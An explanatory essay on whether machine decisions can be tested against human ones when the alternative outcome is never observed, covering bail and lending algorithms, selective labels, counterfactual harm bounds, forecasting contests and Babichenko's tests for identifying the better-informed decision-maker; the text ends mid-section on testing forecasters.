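# Human Judgement as a Benchmark for Better-Performing Machines, and the Problem of the Unseen Alternative

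## The question and the terms it needs

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the arrestee waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts now use an algorithm to inform this decision. It uses recorded facts, such as age and criminal history, to estimate the chance that the arrestee, if released, will miss a court date or commit a new crime. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count in which over 60% of the US population lived in places that used such tools. Hospitals use similar systems to flag patients with sepsis, and lenders use them to predict who will repay.

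People naturally want to know whether such a system chooses better than the person would. Suppose the judge wants to keep an arrestee in jail and the algorithm recommends release. The court can carry out only one of these decisions. If the arrestee stays in jail, nobody will ever find out what he would have done at home. Some people conclude that nobody can test whether a machine chooses better than a human, at least where the two disagree. Whether that follows depends on several distinctions that everyday wording runs together. (*Machine* here means any algorithm or AI system that chooses or recommends, from a simple risk score to a large language model.)

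### Four arrestees

Judges can release an arrestee outright, release them with supervision, set money bail or order detention. The logic is easier to see with two options, so let the choice be between release and detention, and let Y equal 1 if the arrestee commits a new crime before trial and 0 if not. Each arrestee has two *potential outcomes*: Y(release), the value of Y if they are released, and Y(detain), the value if they are detained. The four arrestees in this table are invented. In every row, the court did what the judge decided, and the machine only made a recommendation.

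| Arrestee | Judge | Machine | Y(release) | Y(detain) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adams | release | release | 0 | can never be filled |
| Brown | release | detain | 1 | can never be filled |
| Clark | detain | release | can never be filled | 0 |
| Davis | detain | detain | can never be filled | 0 |

Half the cells are empty, and better record-keeping could not fill them, because each one describes events that did not happen. The potential outcome of a decision that nobody took is called a *counterfactual*. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, whether it is a person, a classroom or a plot of land. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He stressed the word "observe", because there may still be evidence about the missing value.

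Some of the empty cells are easy to fill in. A person in jail cannot burgle a house, so an evaluator can fairly safely write 0 under Y(detain) for Adams and Brown. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same approach in lending, where an applicant who gets no loan cannot default. Y(release) for Clark and Davis is harder to fill in.

Writing Y(release) as a single number also assumes that the outcome depends only on the decision, not on who made it or what the court did with other arrestees. If the judge tells Brown that a computer rated him dangerous, and Brown behaves differently as a result, then his outcome under release no longer has a single value.

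### From one case to many

A *case-level comparison* is a claim that one decision was better than another in a particular case. Answering "Was the machine right about Clark?" requires this kind of comparison. A *decision rule*, which statisticians often call a policy, is a way of choosing, human or machine, that gives a decision for every case. An *average comparison* is between two decision rules, as in "Would the machine do better than this judge over a year of hearings?"

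*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studies an example of a decision rule, a score in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score turns age and criminal history into three risk ratings, which a fixed formula combines with local priorities to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature. A judge's way of deciding is also a decision rule, though nobody can write it down. D'Amour points out that this matters in practice because an evaluator can rerun the machine on any old case file but cannot rerun the judge.

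Averages are easier to get at than single cases because of a small piece of algebra in Holland's paper. Let E stand for the average over all arrestees. Then

E[Y(detain) − Y(release)] = E[Y(detain)] − E[Y(release)].

The right side needs only two separate averages, which can come from different people, although the left side seems to need both outcomes for each person. If some arrestees go home and others stay in jail, the first group gives information about E[Y(release)] and the second about E[Y(detain)]. The same applies to whole decision rules, with one average for the judge's choices and another for the machine's.

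The averages come from defendants whom judges released, and judges do not release people at random. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In machine learning, a label is the recorded answer that a model learns from or is checked against. Data have *selective labels* when the decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome of interest. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would skip a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant.

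D'Amour ran into this as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted to automate small loans. When the machine was stricter than the loan officers, as in the Brown example, its decision was easy to check because the officers had made the loan and the repayment records showed whether the borrower defaulted. When the machine was more lenient, as in the Clark example, the officers had made no loan, so there was no repayment record to check.

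Selective labels also change what a machine learns. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained only on released defendants estimates how likely a new crime is among people whom a judge already thought fit to release. That is narrower than what the model's users want to know, and the estimate may be a poor guide to everyone else.

How poor the estimate is depends on *confounding*, the distortion that arises when an analysis fails to account for something that affects both the decision and the outcome. Suppose Adams and Clark have the same age and criminal record, but the judge released Adams and detained Clark, perhaps because Clark's brother made a threat in the courtroom. The threat may predict trouble, but no database records it, so an evaluator who copies Adams's 0 into Clark's empty cell may be wrong. *Algorithmic Decision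 Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) models this with an unrecorded quantity u that influences both the judge's decision and whether the defendant appears for trial. If u matters a lot, the copied 0 is wrong more often than the records suggest, and the machine's leniency looks safer than it is. The error runs the other way if the unrecorded factor that leads judges to detain goes with a lower chance of crime. This would happen if judges mistook shyness for evasiveness and shy people offended less than others.

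### Counting mistakes

A sensible comparison has to count two kinds of mistake, because an evaluator who counted only crimes would have to prefer the rule "detain everyone". A *false positive* is acting against a harm that would not have happened, such as jailing someone who would not have committed a crime. A *false negative* is failing to act against a harm that does happen, as when the judge released Brown.

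The two mistakes need not be equally bad. The *loss weight*, w, says how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. Ben-Michael and colleagues fix the cost of a false negative at 1 and score each decision rule by its average loss:

average loss = (share of false negatives) + w × (share of false positives).

With w = 1 the two mistakes count the same, and with w below 1 a missed crime is worse than a needless detention. The choice of w is a judgement about what matters and cannot come from the data. The two mistakes tend to harm different people. In lending, a false negative costs the lender money and shows up in the accounts, while a false positive denies a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it and leaves no record of the mistake.

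These definitions use only Y(release), which is a simplification. In Dane County the alternative to release was cash bail, and some people pay bail and are released, so the potential outcome under cash bail could also be 1. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe three types of arrestee: preventable cases, who offend only if released; risky cases, who offend whatever the judge decides; and safe cases, who do not offend under either decision. The formula counts cash bail for a risky arrestee as a correct decision, although it does not prevent the offence. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that accounting for both outcomes would require stronger assumptions.

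In the invented table, the judge made one certain mistake, over Brown, which the machine would have avoided. They agree over Davis, so any mistake there is shared and doesn't affect the comparison. The result therefore depends on Clark. If Clark would have committed a crime, the machine's recommendation was a false negative, and the two are level at one mistake each. If Clark would have behaved, the judge made a false positive as well as the false negative over Brown. The machine's advantage over these four cases is therefore either 0 or 1 + w. Had Brown behaved well, the same reasoning would have put the judge either level or ahead by 1 + w.

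Statisticians call a quantity *identified* when the data and the stated assumptions would fix its value, given enough cases. Neither the judge's total loss nor the machine's advantage is identified here, but the data put *bounds* on that advantage, a range within which it must lie. Collecting a thousand more tables like this one would not narrow the range per table, because each would include another case like Clark's. Only a different way of collecting data or a further assumption would narrow it.

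*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only partial results if judges may have seen things that the records omit. To get a single number, it assumes that, among people with the same records, the judge's choice carries no further information about what they would do, and that people with every kind of record have some real chance of release. The first assumption rules out cases like the one involving Clark's brother, and court records alone cannot confirm it.

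### Rival, grader, standard

So far the judge has been the machine's *rival*, meaning someone whose results it must beat. For example, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless cars with human drivers by counting crashes per million miles in the same areas and years. Only the crash counts matter in this comparison, so nobody needs to admire how the humans drive. The rival is also whoever would do the job without the machine. In the courts, as Liu and colleagues note, the alternative to a risk score is the discretion of the sitting judges, with whatever biases they have.

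A *grader*, unlike a rival, decides which choice was right. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* uses experts this way. Where the outcome is missing but experts consistently make the same decision, the paper's method treats that decision as the missing answer. If every judge would have detained Clark, the evaluator writes 1 in his empty cell. This is reasonable if the judges agree because of their expertise, but if they agree because of a shared prejudice, a machine that correctly disagrees is marked wrong. A machine can beat a rival by any margin, but however good it is, it cannot outscore the graders on cases where their verdict is the answer key.

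Human judgement can also set a *standard of acceptable conduct*. Section 2 of the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires principles that aim at a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". Clinch and Chamberlayne point out in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous* that this idealised driver is a higher standard than the average driver, who may be tired or distracted. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the government's 2026 draft bases the principles on behaviours, such as keeping control of the vehicle and driving predictably, and sets no numerical targets. Parliament must approve the final version before it takes effect.

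39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* quotes a second aim from the same section of the Act, that road safety should be better with these vehicles "than it would otherwise be". This aim compares average safety with a counterfactual. A fleet could meet it by crashing less than ordinary drivers and still fall short of the careful and competent driver.

### What "non-comparable" can mean

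People who say that a human choice and a machine choice are non-comparable may have any of three complaints in mind.

They may mean that nobody observed the alternative. This is the complaint about Clark, and it is true of every decision, including decisions between two human judges or two drugs. It prevents anyone from directly observing the case-level comparison, but it does not by itself rule out an average comparison.

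They may mean that no past case is similar enough to learn from. Evaluators fill gaps by looking at a *reference class*, the set of past cases that they treat as similar enough to the present one. Holland's example is a light switch. Someone who flicks it and sees the lamp come on feels sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment ago and lamps do not usually turn themselves on. If the lamp had been flickering all evening, that person would no longer be sure. Bail hearings happen in great numbers, so most arrestees have a decent reference class, but the first person arrested under a new criminal statute may not. The choice of class can be contentious even when data are plentiful. National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* reports that, under the British draft principles, comparisons with human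 drivers should be representative of comparable locations and circumstances, and someone has to decide which locations are comparable.

Or they may mean that the two outcomes share no measure of value. Suppose an evaluator had the complete table, and it showed that detaining Clark prevented a burglary at a neighbour's home but made him lose his job and three months with his daughter. Someone could still deny that either outcome was better, or that the two were equally good. Philosophers call such outcomes *incommensurable*. Calling them incommensurable is an objection to using any loss weight, since every value of w sets a rate of exchange between the two harms. People who only disagree about the right w can each still rank the outcomes, and an evaluator can work out, for each value of w, whether the data favour the judge, favour the machine or leave the matter open.

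## The argument that the comparison cannot be tested

Written out in steps, the argument is short.

1. When someone has to choose between two options, only one of them ever happens.
2. "The machine chose better than the person" is a claim about the option that did not happen.
3. Nobody can test a claim about something that nobody ever observes.
4. So nobody can test whether the machine chose better.

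The same reasoning would imply that nobody can test a new drug against an old one. But people do run such tests, so at least one premise must be false, or true only in a narrower sense than the conclusion needs.

### Forecasts and replays

Even if only one option ever happens, forecasts can still be compared, because a forecast does not normally change the event. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance that oil will end the month above $80 a barrel, another gives 40%, and it does end above $80. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 0.3² = 0.09 and the second scores 0.6² = 0.36. Both forecasts are scored against the same observed oil price, so comparing them requires no counterfactual.

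People and machines now regularly compete at forecasting. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Metaculus is a forecasting website, and hundreds of entrants had predicted outcomes such as the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the contest covered only about four months.

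Metaculus made a stricter comparison in spring 2026, when ten professional forecasters and a team of leading bots answered the same 99 questions. The bot team's average score against the professionals was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals were slightly ahead, but luck could explain the gap. A year earlier the bots had scored −20.03. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also interprets its results as parity rather than a machine lead, but it extrapolates from forecasts last collected from superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) in 2024. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, likens the tournament wins to exhibition results. There is therefore still disagreement about who is ahead,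 but more questions and better human opponents could settle it.

A defender of the argument can reply that most choices are not like this. The judge's ruling changes what Clark can do, and a doctor's prescription changes what happens to the patient. Skill at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to predicting the effects of a choice. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* separates the conditional question of whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026 from the causal question of whether a Democratic win would make the economy worse. The answer to the conditional question could be yes merely because a bad economy won the Democrats the election and then continued. If the Democrats win, someone can score the conditional forecast against what happens in 2027. Nobody can score the causal forecast this way, because nobody can also observe the 2027 that would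 have followed a Democratic loss.

In a game, the alternative can be played out. A chess player who regrets a move can set the pieces up again and try the other one. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, do this systematically with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Forecasters read a report on a game at turn 60 and predict its later course. The researchers can then copy the saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government or the gold in its treasury, and play the copy forward too. Each branch has its own result, so a forecast about the effect of the change can be scored. However, Freeciv is a simplified world with rule-based opponents, and Lee and colleagues describe their causal questions as demonstrations rather than a full test.

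Holland gives two conditions that explain why replaying works in a game but seldom in life. The response to an option must not depend on when someone tries it, and trying one option must not change the response to the next. A saved game meets both because the computer restores everything to its earlier state. In his contrasting example, a fourth-grade pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot then take the standard one as the child she was before. Clark can't go back either, so the first premise is true for choices like the judge's.

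### What "better" is a claim about

"Chose better" in the second premise can mean that the choice turned out better or that it had better prospects given what was known at the time. Someone who refuses an even-money bet that a fair die will land on six chooses better in the second sense, whether or not it lands on six. If "the machine chose better" is meant in that sense, seeing Clark's conduct after release, even if that were possible, would not settle whether it is true, because a sensible release can end in a burglary.

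This reading helps less than it may seem to, because the prospects are still those of an option that nobody took. We know that refusing the bet was sensible because other dice land on six about one time in six. A claim about Clark's chance of offending needs similar support from other people's cases. So the objection works only if observations of other cases can count as a test, which the third premise seems to deny.

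### Why averages escape

Scientists often test claims about things nobody has observed. Geologists, for example, learn about the Earth's core from the earthquake waves that pass through it. But the core exists and affects the waves, whereas Clark's release never took place and so affected nothing. Evidence about what would have followed the release therefore has to come from somewhere else.

Holland describes two solutions. The first, which he calls the scientific solution, is to find something that behaves the same way every time. A scientist who has studied a piece of laboratory equipment closely may come to believe that, without the treatment, it would give the same reading today as it did yesterday. The scientist then applies the treatment today and compares the two readings. No observation can make certain the assumption that the equipment has not changed, but Holland points out that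 science has made great progress this way.

The other solution, which he calls statistical, is the comparison of averages already described for the arrestees. Suppose a doctor and a machine each choose a treatment for every patient in a hospital, and a coin toss decides whose choice the hospital carries out. Success means that the patient recovers, which is visible whichever treatment the patient gets, so this case is simpler than bail. Of 1,000 patients, 500 get the doctor's choice and 350 of them recover. The other 500 get the machine's choice and 400 recover. The estimated success rates are 70% and 80%, although nobody has seen the same patient under both choices.

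The coin matters because the result of a toss doesn't depend on anything about the patients, including facts that no record contains. The two groups therefore differ only by chance, so the results for the doctor's 500 show roughly what would have happened to the machine's 500 under the doctor. Holland says that both solutions still rest on assumptions that are usually untestable. But someone who rejects the hospital's result has to say which assumption fails and why. Pointing out that each patient had only one treatment is not enough, because the method doesn't require more than one.

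So the third premise is false if testing a claim means finding evidence that bears on it. If testing means observing both outcomes in the same case, the premise is true but does not show that average comparisons are untestable.

### What the averages leave open

The hospital now knows that the machine's choices succeed more often. It may also want to know how many patients the machine made worse off. These are the patients, b in every 100, who would have recovered under the doctor's choice but do not recover under the machine's. The known success rates fix the totals in this table, so b determines every other cell.

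| Per 100 patients | Machine's choice succeeds | Machine's choice fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor's choice succeeds | 70 − b | b | 70 |
| Doctor's choice fails | 10 + b | 20 − b | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

No cell can hold fewer than zero patients, so b cannot be below 0 or above 20. If b is 0, the machine rescues 10 patients in every 100 and harms none. If b is 20, it rescues 30 and harms 20. Both produce the same success rates, so treating more patients would not show which is true.

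Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls this quantity the fraction negatively affected and gives the general formula for its bounds. He proves that the data fix its exact value only if, within each group of people with the same recorded characteristics, at least one of the two options would lead to the same outcome for everybody. Ordinary data do not meet this condition, and a randomised experiment does not help.

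Patients' recorded characteristics can still narrow the range. Suppose that 250 patients in every 1,000 are hard cases, in which the doctor's choices succeed 10% of the time and the machine's 80%. In the other 750, the doctor succeeds 90% of the time and the machine 80%. The overall rates are still 70% and 80%. Applying the table to each group separately gives between 0 and 25 patients harmed among the hard cases, and between 75 and 150 among the rest. The machine therefore harms between 7.5% and 17.5% of all patients, which rules out the possibility that it harms nobody. If the hospital used the machine for the hard cases and the doctor for the others, 87.5% of patients would recover, more than if it used either one throughout.

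Another way to narrow the range is to assume limits on the correlation between the two outcomes, as Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) do in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*. The correlation is high if the patients who would recover under one option are mostly those who would recover under the other. In the hospital example, a correlation between 0 and 0.5 would put the harmed share between about 5% and 14%. Wu and colleagues stress that, under such an assumption, a treatment with a positive average effect can be certain to harm some people. The weak point is the assumed correlation, because nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient.

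Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, show why b matters even when the success rates are known. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The recovery rates are identical, but Treatment 1 kills no one, while Treatment 2 kills some people who would have lived without it, a group that Richens and colleagues put at 10% of all patients. They say that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1, which makes sense only if something besides the recovery rate matters.

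By the reasoning in the table, recovery rates of 50% untreated and 80% treated are compatible with either treatment harming anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients. Richens and colleagues get the exact figure of 10% by specifying how the treatments work. In their model, a fifth of patients are allergic to Treatment 2, and the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered untreated. With the same recovery rates, Treatment 2 would harm nobody on this definition if the allergy affected only people who would have died untreated, and 20% of patients if it affected only people who would have recovered.

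How much this matters for choosing between the doctor and the machine depends on how heavily someone weighs harm. Count each rescued patient as 1 and each harmed patient as h. The machine's net benefit per 100 patients is then

(10 + b) − h × b = 10 − (h − 1) × b.

If harming a patient is only as bad as failing to rescue one (h = 1), the unknown b drops out and the machine comes out ahead by its ten extra recoveries. Since b is at most 20, the machine also comes out ahead for any h below 1.5. Someone who thinks harming a patient is three times as bad as failing to rescue one should judge the machine better only if b is below 5, and the success rates are not enough to determine whether it is.

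That calculation treats the doctor's choice as the default. Richens and colleagues define harm relative to a default action, so the amount of harm depends on which action is the default. If the machine were already in charge, switching back to the doctor would harm 10 + b patients per 100, which is at least 10. A rule against causing harm therefore favours whichever is already in charge, and the choice of default needs a defence.

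### Whether there is a fact to know

So far we have treated b as a number that exists but that nobody can find out. This assumes there is a definite answer to what would have happened to each patient under the other treatment. Philosophers who study counterfactual conditionals (sentences of the form "if A had happened, C would have happened") disagree about whether there is always such an answer.

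Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard accounts of counterfactual sentences in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Both use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. "If the judge had released Clark, he would have offended" is true, roughly, if Clark offends in the worlds where the judge releases him and everything else stays as close as possible to how it actually was. The accounts differ over whether there is a single closest world. Stalnaker's theory selects one, so either Clark would have offended or he would not have. Lewis allows ties. A world where the judge releases Clark in the morning may be as close as one where the judge releases him in the afternoon, and Clark might offend in only one of them. On Lewis's account, "he would have offended" and "he would not have offended" are then both false. Stalnaker says that in a tie neither sentence is definitely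 true, although it is still true that one or the other holds.

Anyone who writes Y(release) as a single 0 or 1 sides with Stalnaker. Alan Hájek's manuscript *Most Counterfactuals Are False* takes the opposite view much further. If a coin that nobody tossed might have landed tails, he argues, then it is not true that it would have landed heads. Chance is involved in almost everything, so the same reasoning makes most everyday claims about what would have happened false. Claims about chances may still be true, such as the claim that Clark would have had a 20% chance of offending, even if nothing more definite is true.

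In the replayed games, for example, the same saved position can lead to different endings if the game draws different random numbers. Lee and colleagues suggest playing each position many times and scoring forecasts against how often each ending occurs. The answer to what "would have happened" after a different move would then be a set of frequencies, and there may be nothing further to discover.

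If Hájek is right, some questions about individual cases have no hidden answer, but comparisons of prospects still make sense. Suppose Clark has a 20% chance of committing a crime if released and, as in the bail example, a missed crime counts as a loss of 1 and a needless detention as a loss of w. Releasing him has an expected loss of 0.2. Detaining him has an expected loss of 0.8w, because there is an 80% chance that he would have behaved. Release is therefore the better bet whenever w is above 0.25. The 20% still has to come from other people's cases, but the calculation doesn't require an answer about what Clark himself would have done.

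Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, reaches a similar position from statistics. He agrees that nobody can observe a counterfactual or check assumptions about one by observation, but he denies that this prevents anyone from learning the effects of an action. Someone choosing between two treatments needs to know how likely each outcome is under each treatment. These two separate sets of probabilities can both come from past patients. The decision-maker never has to pair the outcome a patient had with the one that patient would have had under the other treatment. On this approach, the hospital can choose between the doctor and the machine without b.

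Pearl (2000), in a published comment on Dawid's paper, replied that counterfactuals have as clear an empirical content as any scientific law. For example, we can use the law relating weight to stretch to calculate how far a spring would have stretched yesterday under twice the load, and anyone who doubts the law can hang the double load today. This reply works less well for patients than for springs, which are the same from one day to the next. Richens and colleagues' 10% also follows from a model of how things work, but the recovery rates fit rival models equally well, so the figure depends on which model is chosen. Doctors could replace that assumption with evidence if they could test for the allergy and for whatever lets some patients recover unaided.

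The dispute has practical consequences. Pearl and others proposed a new approach to personalised treatment decisions. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) called it "dangerously misguided" and said nobody should use it in practice. Dawid's approach is enough for a hospital that cares only about how many patients recover.

### The part that survives

The argument fails against the claim that one decision rule succeeds more often than another, because testing that claim does not require two outcomes from the same case. It holds against claims that do require them, unless someone can replay the case or knows enough about how it works to infer the missing outcome. One such claim is "the machine was right about Clark", read as a claim about what he would have done. Another is "the machine harmed fewer than 5% of patients". Although this claim is about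 a whole population, even a very large study may not settle it. The data can still give bounds, and in the example with hard and easy cases they were tight enough to show that the claim was false.

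## Who is better informed, judged from the record alone

The hospital could compare the doctor with the machine because a coin toss decided whose choice took effect. Most workplaces have no such coin toss. The judge makes every ruling and the machine only recommends, so the record contains the rulings, the recommendations and the results of the rulings. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks what an outsider can learn from such a record. His main example is a government and the opposition that criticises it, but the model covers any pair in which a *decision-maker* acts and an *adviser* proposes.

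In every period, the two agents each pick one option from the same list, but only the decision-maker's pick takes effect. An observer sees both picks and the result of the decision-maker's. One agent is better informed, which here means it knows everything the other knows plus something that sometimes changes which option is best. The observer tries to find out which agent that is.

### Two situations, one record

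Babichenko's clearest example has a safe option that always pays 2 and a risky option that pays either 1 or 3. If the risky option has a probability p of paying 3, it pays 1 + 2p on average, so it beats the safe option when p is above one half. Suppose for now that each agent picks the option it expects to pay more, without caring how it looks to the observer.

The observer finds three kinds of period, each a third of the record. The last two columns, which the observer cannot see, give the probability that the better-informed agent would assign to the risky option paying 3.

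| Decision | Advice | Result | Chance of 3 if the adviser knows more | Chance of 3 if the decision-maker knows more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| safe | safe | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| safe | risky | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| risky | risky | 3 four times in five, otherwise 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the decision-maker knows less than the adviser, she cannot tell the periods in the top two rows apart. She puts the chance at 0.4 in both, the average of 0 and 0.8, and chooses the safe option. If she knows more, the adviser cannot tell the periods in the bottom two rows apart. He puts the chance at 0.6 in both, the average of 0.4 and 0.8, and recommends the risky option.

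When they disagree and the adviser knows more, the risky option would have paid 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6 on average, so following him would have gained 0.6 per period. If the decision-maker knows more, it would have paid 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8 on average, and following the adviser would have lost 0.2 per period. The record is the same in both cases, and adding more periods would not change its proportions.

This is Clark's problem again, with detention as the safe option and release as the risky one. The example shows only that some records are useless for this purpose, not that all are. If the decision-maker had sometimes taken the risky option against advice, as the judge did with Brown, the results would have been some evidence of whether she was right to do so.

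### When both agents play to win

People may act differently when they know they are being tested. Babichenko takes the extreme case, in which both agents care only about the observer's verdict and not about the results. He concentrates on *scoring tests*, which turn each period's decision, advice and result into a number and average the numbers over the whole record. The test picks the decision-maker as better informed if the average is above zero, the adviser if it is below zero, and whichever agent the observer named in advance if it is exactly zero.

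He proves that one such test always works in the long run, provided both agents choose at the same time. With two options, the score is the result if the two picks match and minus the result if they differ. With n options, a mismatch counts for only 1/(n − 1) as much, because matching is harder. All results are positive numbers, and ties go to the decision-maker. So the decision-maker tries to match the adviser, the adviser tries to avoid a match, and the amount at stake depends on which option the decision-maker takes.

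This causes trouble for decisions. Suppose everyone knows that one option is worth K and the other is worth 1. The scores are then as follows.

| | Adviser names the K option | Adviser names the 1 option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision-maker takes the K option | K | −K |
| Decision-maker takes the 1 option | −1 | 1 |

Let K be 9. A decision-maker who always takes the better option will lose 9 every time, because the adviser will name the other one. To be safe, she has to choose at random in proportions the adviser can't exploit, so the chance of taking the better option times 9 must equal the chance of taking the worse one times 1. She takes the better option one time in ten, and the public gets 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 per period on average instead of 9. In general, she takes it with probability 1/(K + 1), so the average result stays below 2 however large K is.

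The same oddity makes the test work, because only someone who knows which option is better can use the right proportions. Suppose that in each period one option pays 9 and the other pays 1, at random, and only the adviser knows which is which. He can win by always naming the worse one. When the decision-maker takes the better option, their picks differ and the score is −9. When she takes the worse one, their picks match and the score is 1. Since she is guessing, each happens half the time, and the average is −4. If she were the one who knew, she could keep the average at zero with the one-in-ten mixture, and she would win the tie. The observer can therefore tell who knows more, although in the first case the adviser wins by always giving bad advice.

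Oddly, the observer can tell schemers apart but not honest agents, and Babichenko calls the positive result surprising. One reason for the difference is that the contest forces the decision-maker to be unpredictable, so she takes every option some of the time, whereas the honest decision-maker in the earlier example never took the risky option against advice.

The test may also need a very long record. If the adviser is better informed and can push the average score down to −δ, Babichenko's guarantee for a finite record starts at 16/δ⁴ periods, which is 160,000 for δ = 0.1. A shorter record might be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover it.

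A better score would not fix the bad decisions. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed agent can guarantee more than half of the welfare the decision-maker could have achieved by trying. Tossing a coin to choose between the options already reaches half.

The proof uses very unequal payoffs. The safe option pays 1,000, and the risky one pays either 1 or a billion. The decision-maker should take the risky option if she believes the billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance, because the option is then worth about a million, and the safe one if she believes the billion has no chance. Average scores change linearly with the probability, and these two beliefs differ by only 0.001, so her behaviour in the contest cannot change much from one to the other. A test that leads her to take the risky option more than half the time when it is worth about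 a million also leads her to take it about half the time when it is worth 1.

### When one agent moves second

An opposition usually hears the government's decision before it responds, and a judge usually sees the machine's recommendation before ruling. Babichenko proves that no scoring test works in general for such cases, even with two options, an endless record and no requirement that the decisions be good.

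One exception closely resembles bail. If one option is safe, the other is risky and the adviser speaks first, a scoring test can identify the better-informed agent. A period scores zero if the decision-maker plays safe. If she takes the risky option, the score is how much worse the adviser's pick did than the alternative. Suppose the safe option pays 2 and the risky one pays 1 or 3. If the adviser recommended safe and she took the risky option, the score is 1 when the risky option pays 3 and −1 when it pays 1. Ties go to the adviser. If he knows more, he can give good advice, and nothing she does will make it look bad on average.

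If the decision-maker knows more than her adviser, she wins the test by taking the risky option whenever she knows his advice is wrong and the safe option otherwise. Nobody would want a court to run this test, because the judge would have to release people she believes are dangerous whenever the machine wrongly recommends release, to get its error on the record. She would also have to detain people whenever the machine rightly recommends release.

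If the decision-maker moves first, no scoring test works, even in the safe-and-risky case. An adviser may know that playing safe was a mistake, but he cannot prove it, because nobody will see how the risky option would have turned out. An algorithm that reviews rulings after the fact has the same problem.

Some of these limits come from using only scoring tests, which treat every period alike. A more general test can hold the contest only in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which make up 1,000 of the first million periods and an ever smaller share after that. In the other periods, the observer motivates the decision-maker to do well by promising a small chance that the verdict will depend on her results instead of the contest. When both agents choose at once, this removes the one-half limit. The test identifies the better-informed agent with a probability as close to 1 as the observer likes,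 and the long-run results are as good as they could be.

Babichenko proves a narrower negative result for the case where the decision-maker moves first, and it also covers general tests, apart from some badly behaved ones. No such test can both identify the better-informed agent and ensure that the decision-maker takes the best option in every period. In his proof, an ignorant adviser copies what a knowledgeable one would say, and whenever the decision-maker takes the safe option, nothing will ever contradict the ignorant adviser. It is still unknown whether a general test could identify the better-informed agent if some bad decisions were allowed.

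### What would make the problem easy

Babichenko changes the model in four ways, and each change removes the difficulty. The most obvious is to let the observer see the payoff every option would have given. The agent whose picks have the higher average payoff is then the better informed, and both agents have an incentive to pick well.

The observer could also tell who is better informed by knowing what information the two agents hold between them, even without knowing who holds which. In the honest example, the decision-maker averages 2.2 per period whichever agent knows more. If the adviser knows more, someone with his information could have averaged (2 + 2.6 + 2.6)/3 = 2.4, so an observer who knew this would conclude that the decision-maker lacks that information. If the decision-maker knows more, 2.2 is the most anyone could have achieved. Real evaluators rarely know this much about what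 a judge has noticed.

If the agents swapped roles, the observer could compare their results directly. A trial allows this comparison by assigning the deciding role at random.

The remaining change is to ask both agents for a forecast of what will follow from the action that the decision-maker actually takes. This one needs neither an experiment nor a view of the alternatives. Suppose a judge releases 100 people, having put each one's chance of rearrest at 40%, while the machine put it at 20%. Police rearrest 22 of them. The machine misses by 0.8 on each of the 22 and by 0.2 on each of the other 78, so its mean squared error is

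(22 × 0.8² + 78 × 0.2²)/100 = 0.172.

The judge's is

(22 × 0.6² + 78 × 0.4²)/100 = 0.204.

The machine forecast better, and showing this didn't require guessing what would have happened under a different ruling. Forecasters also score better if they can tell people with a high chance from people with a low one. Someone who gives all 100 people the same chance does best by saying 22%, which scores 0.1716. Someone who correctly gave 50 of them a 4% chance and the other 50 a 40% chance would score 0.139.

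### Why a second forecaster helps

Economists and game theorists had long studied how to test forecasters, and they found that testing one forecaster alone is surprisingly hard. A natural test is to check *calibration*, or whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) points out that forecasters can often be calibrated without knowing the underlying probabilities. In a town where it rains every other day, for example, someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated.

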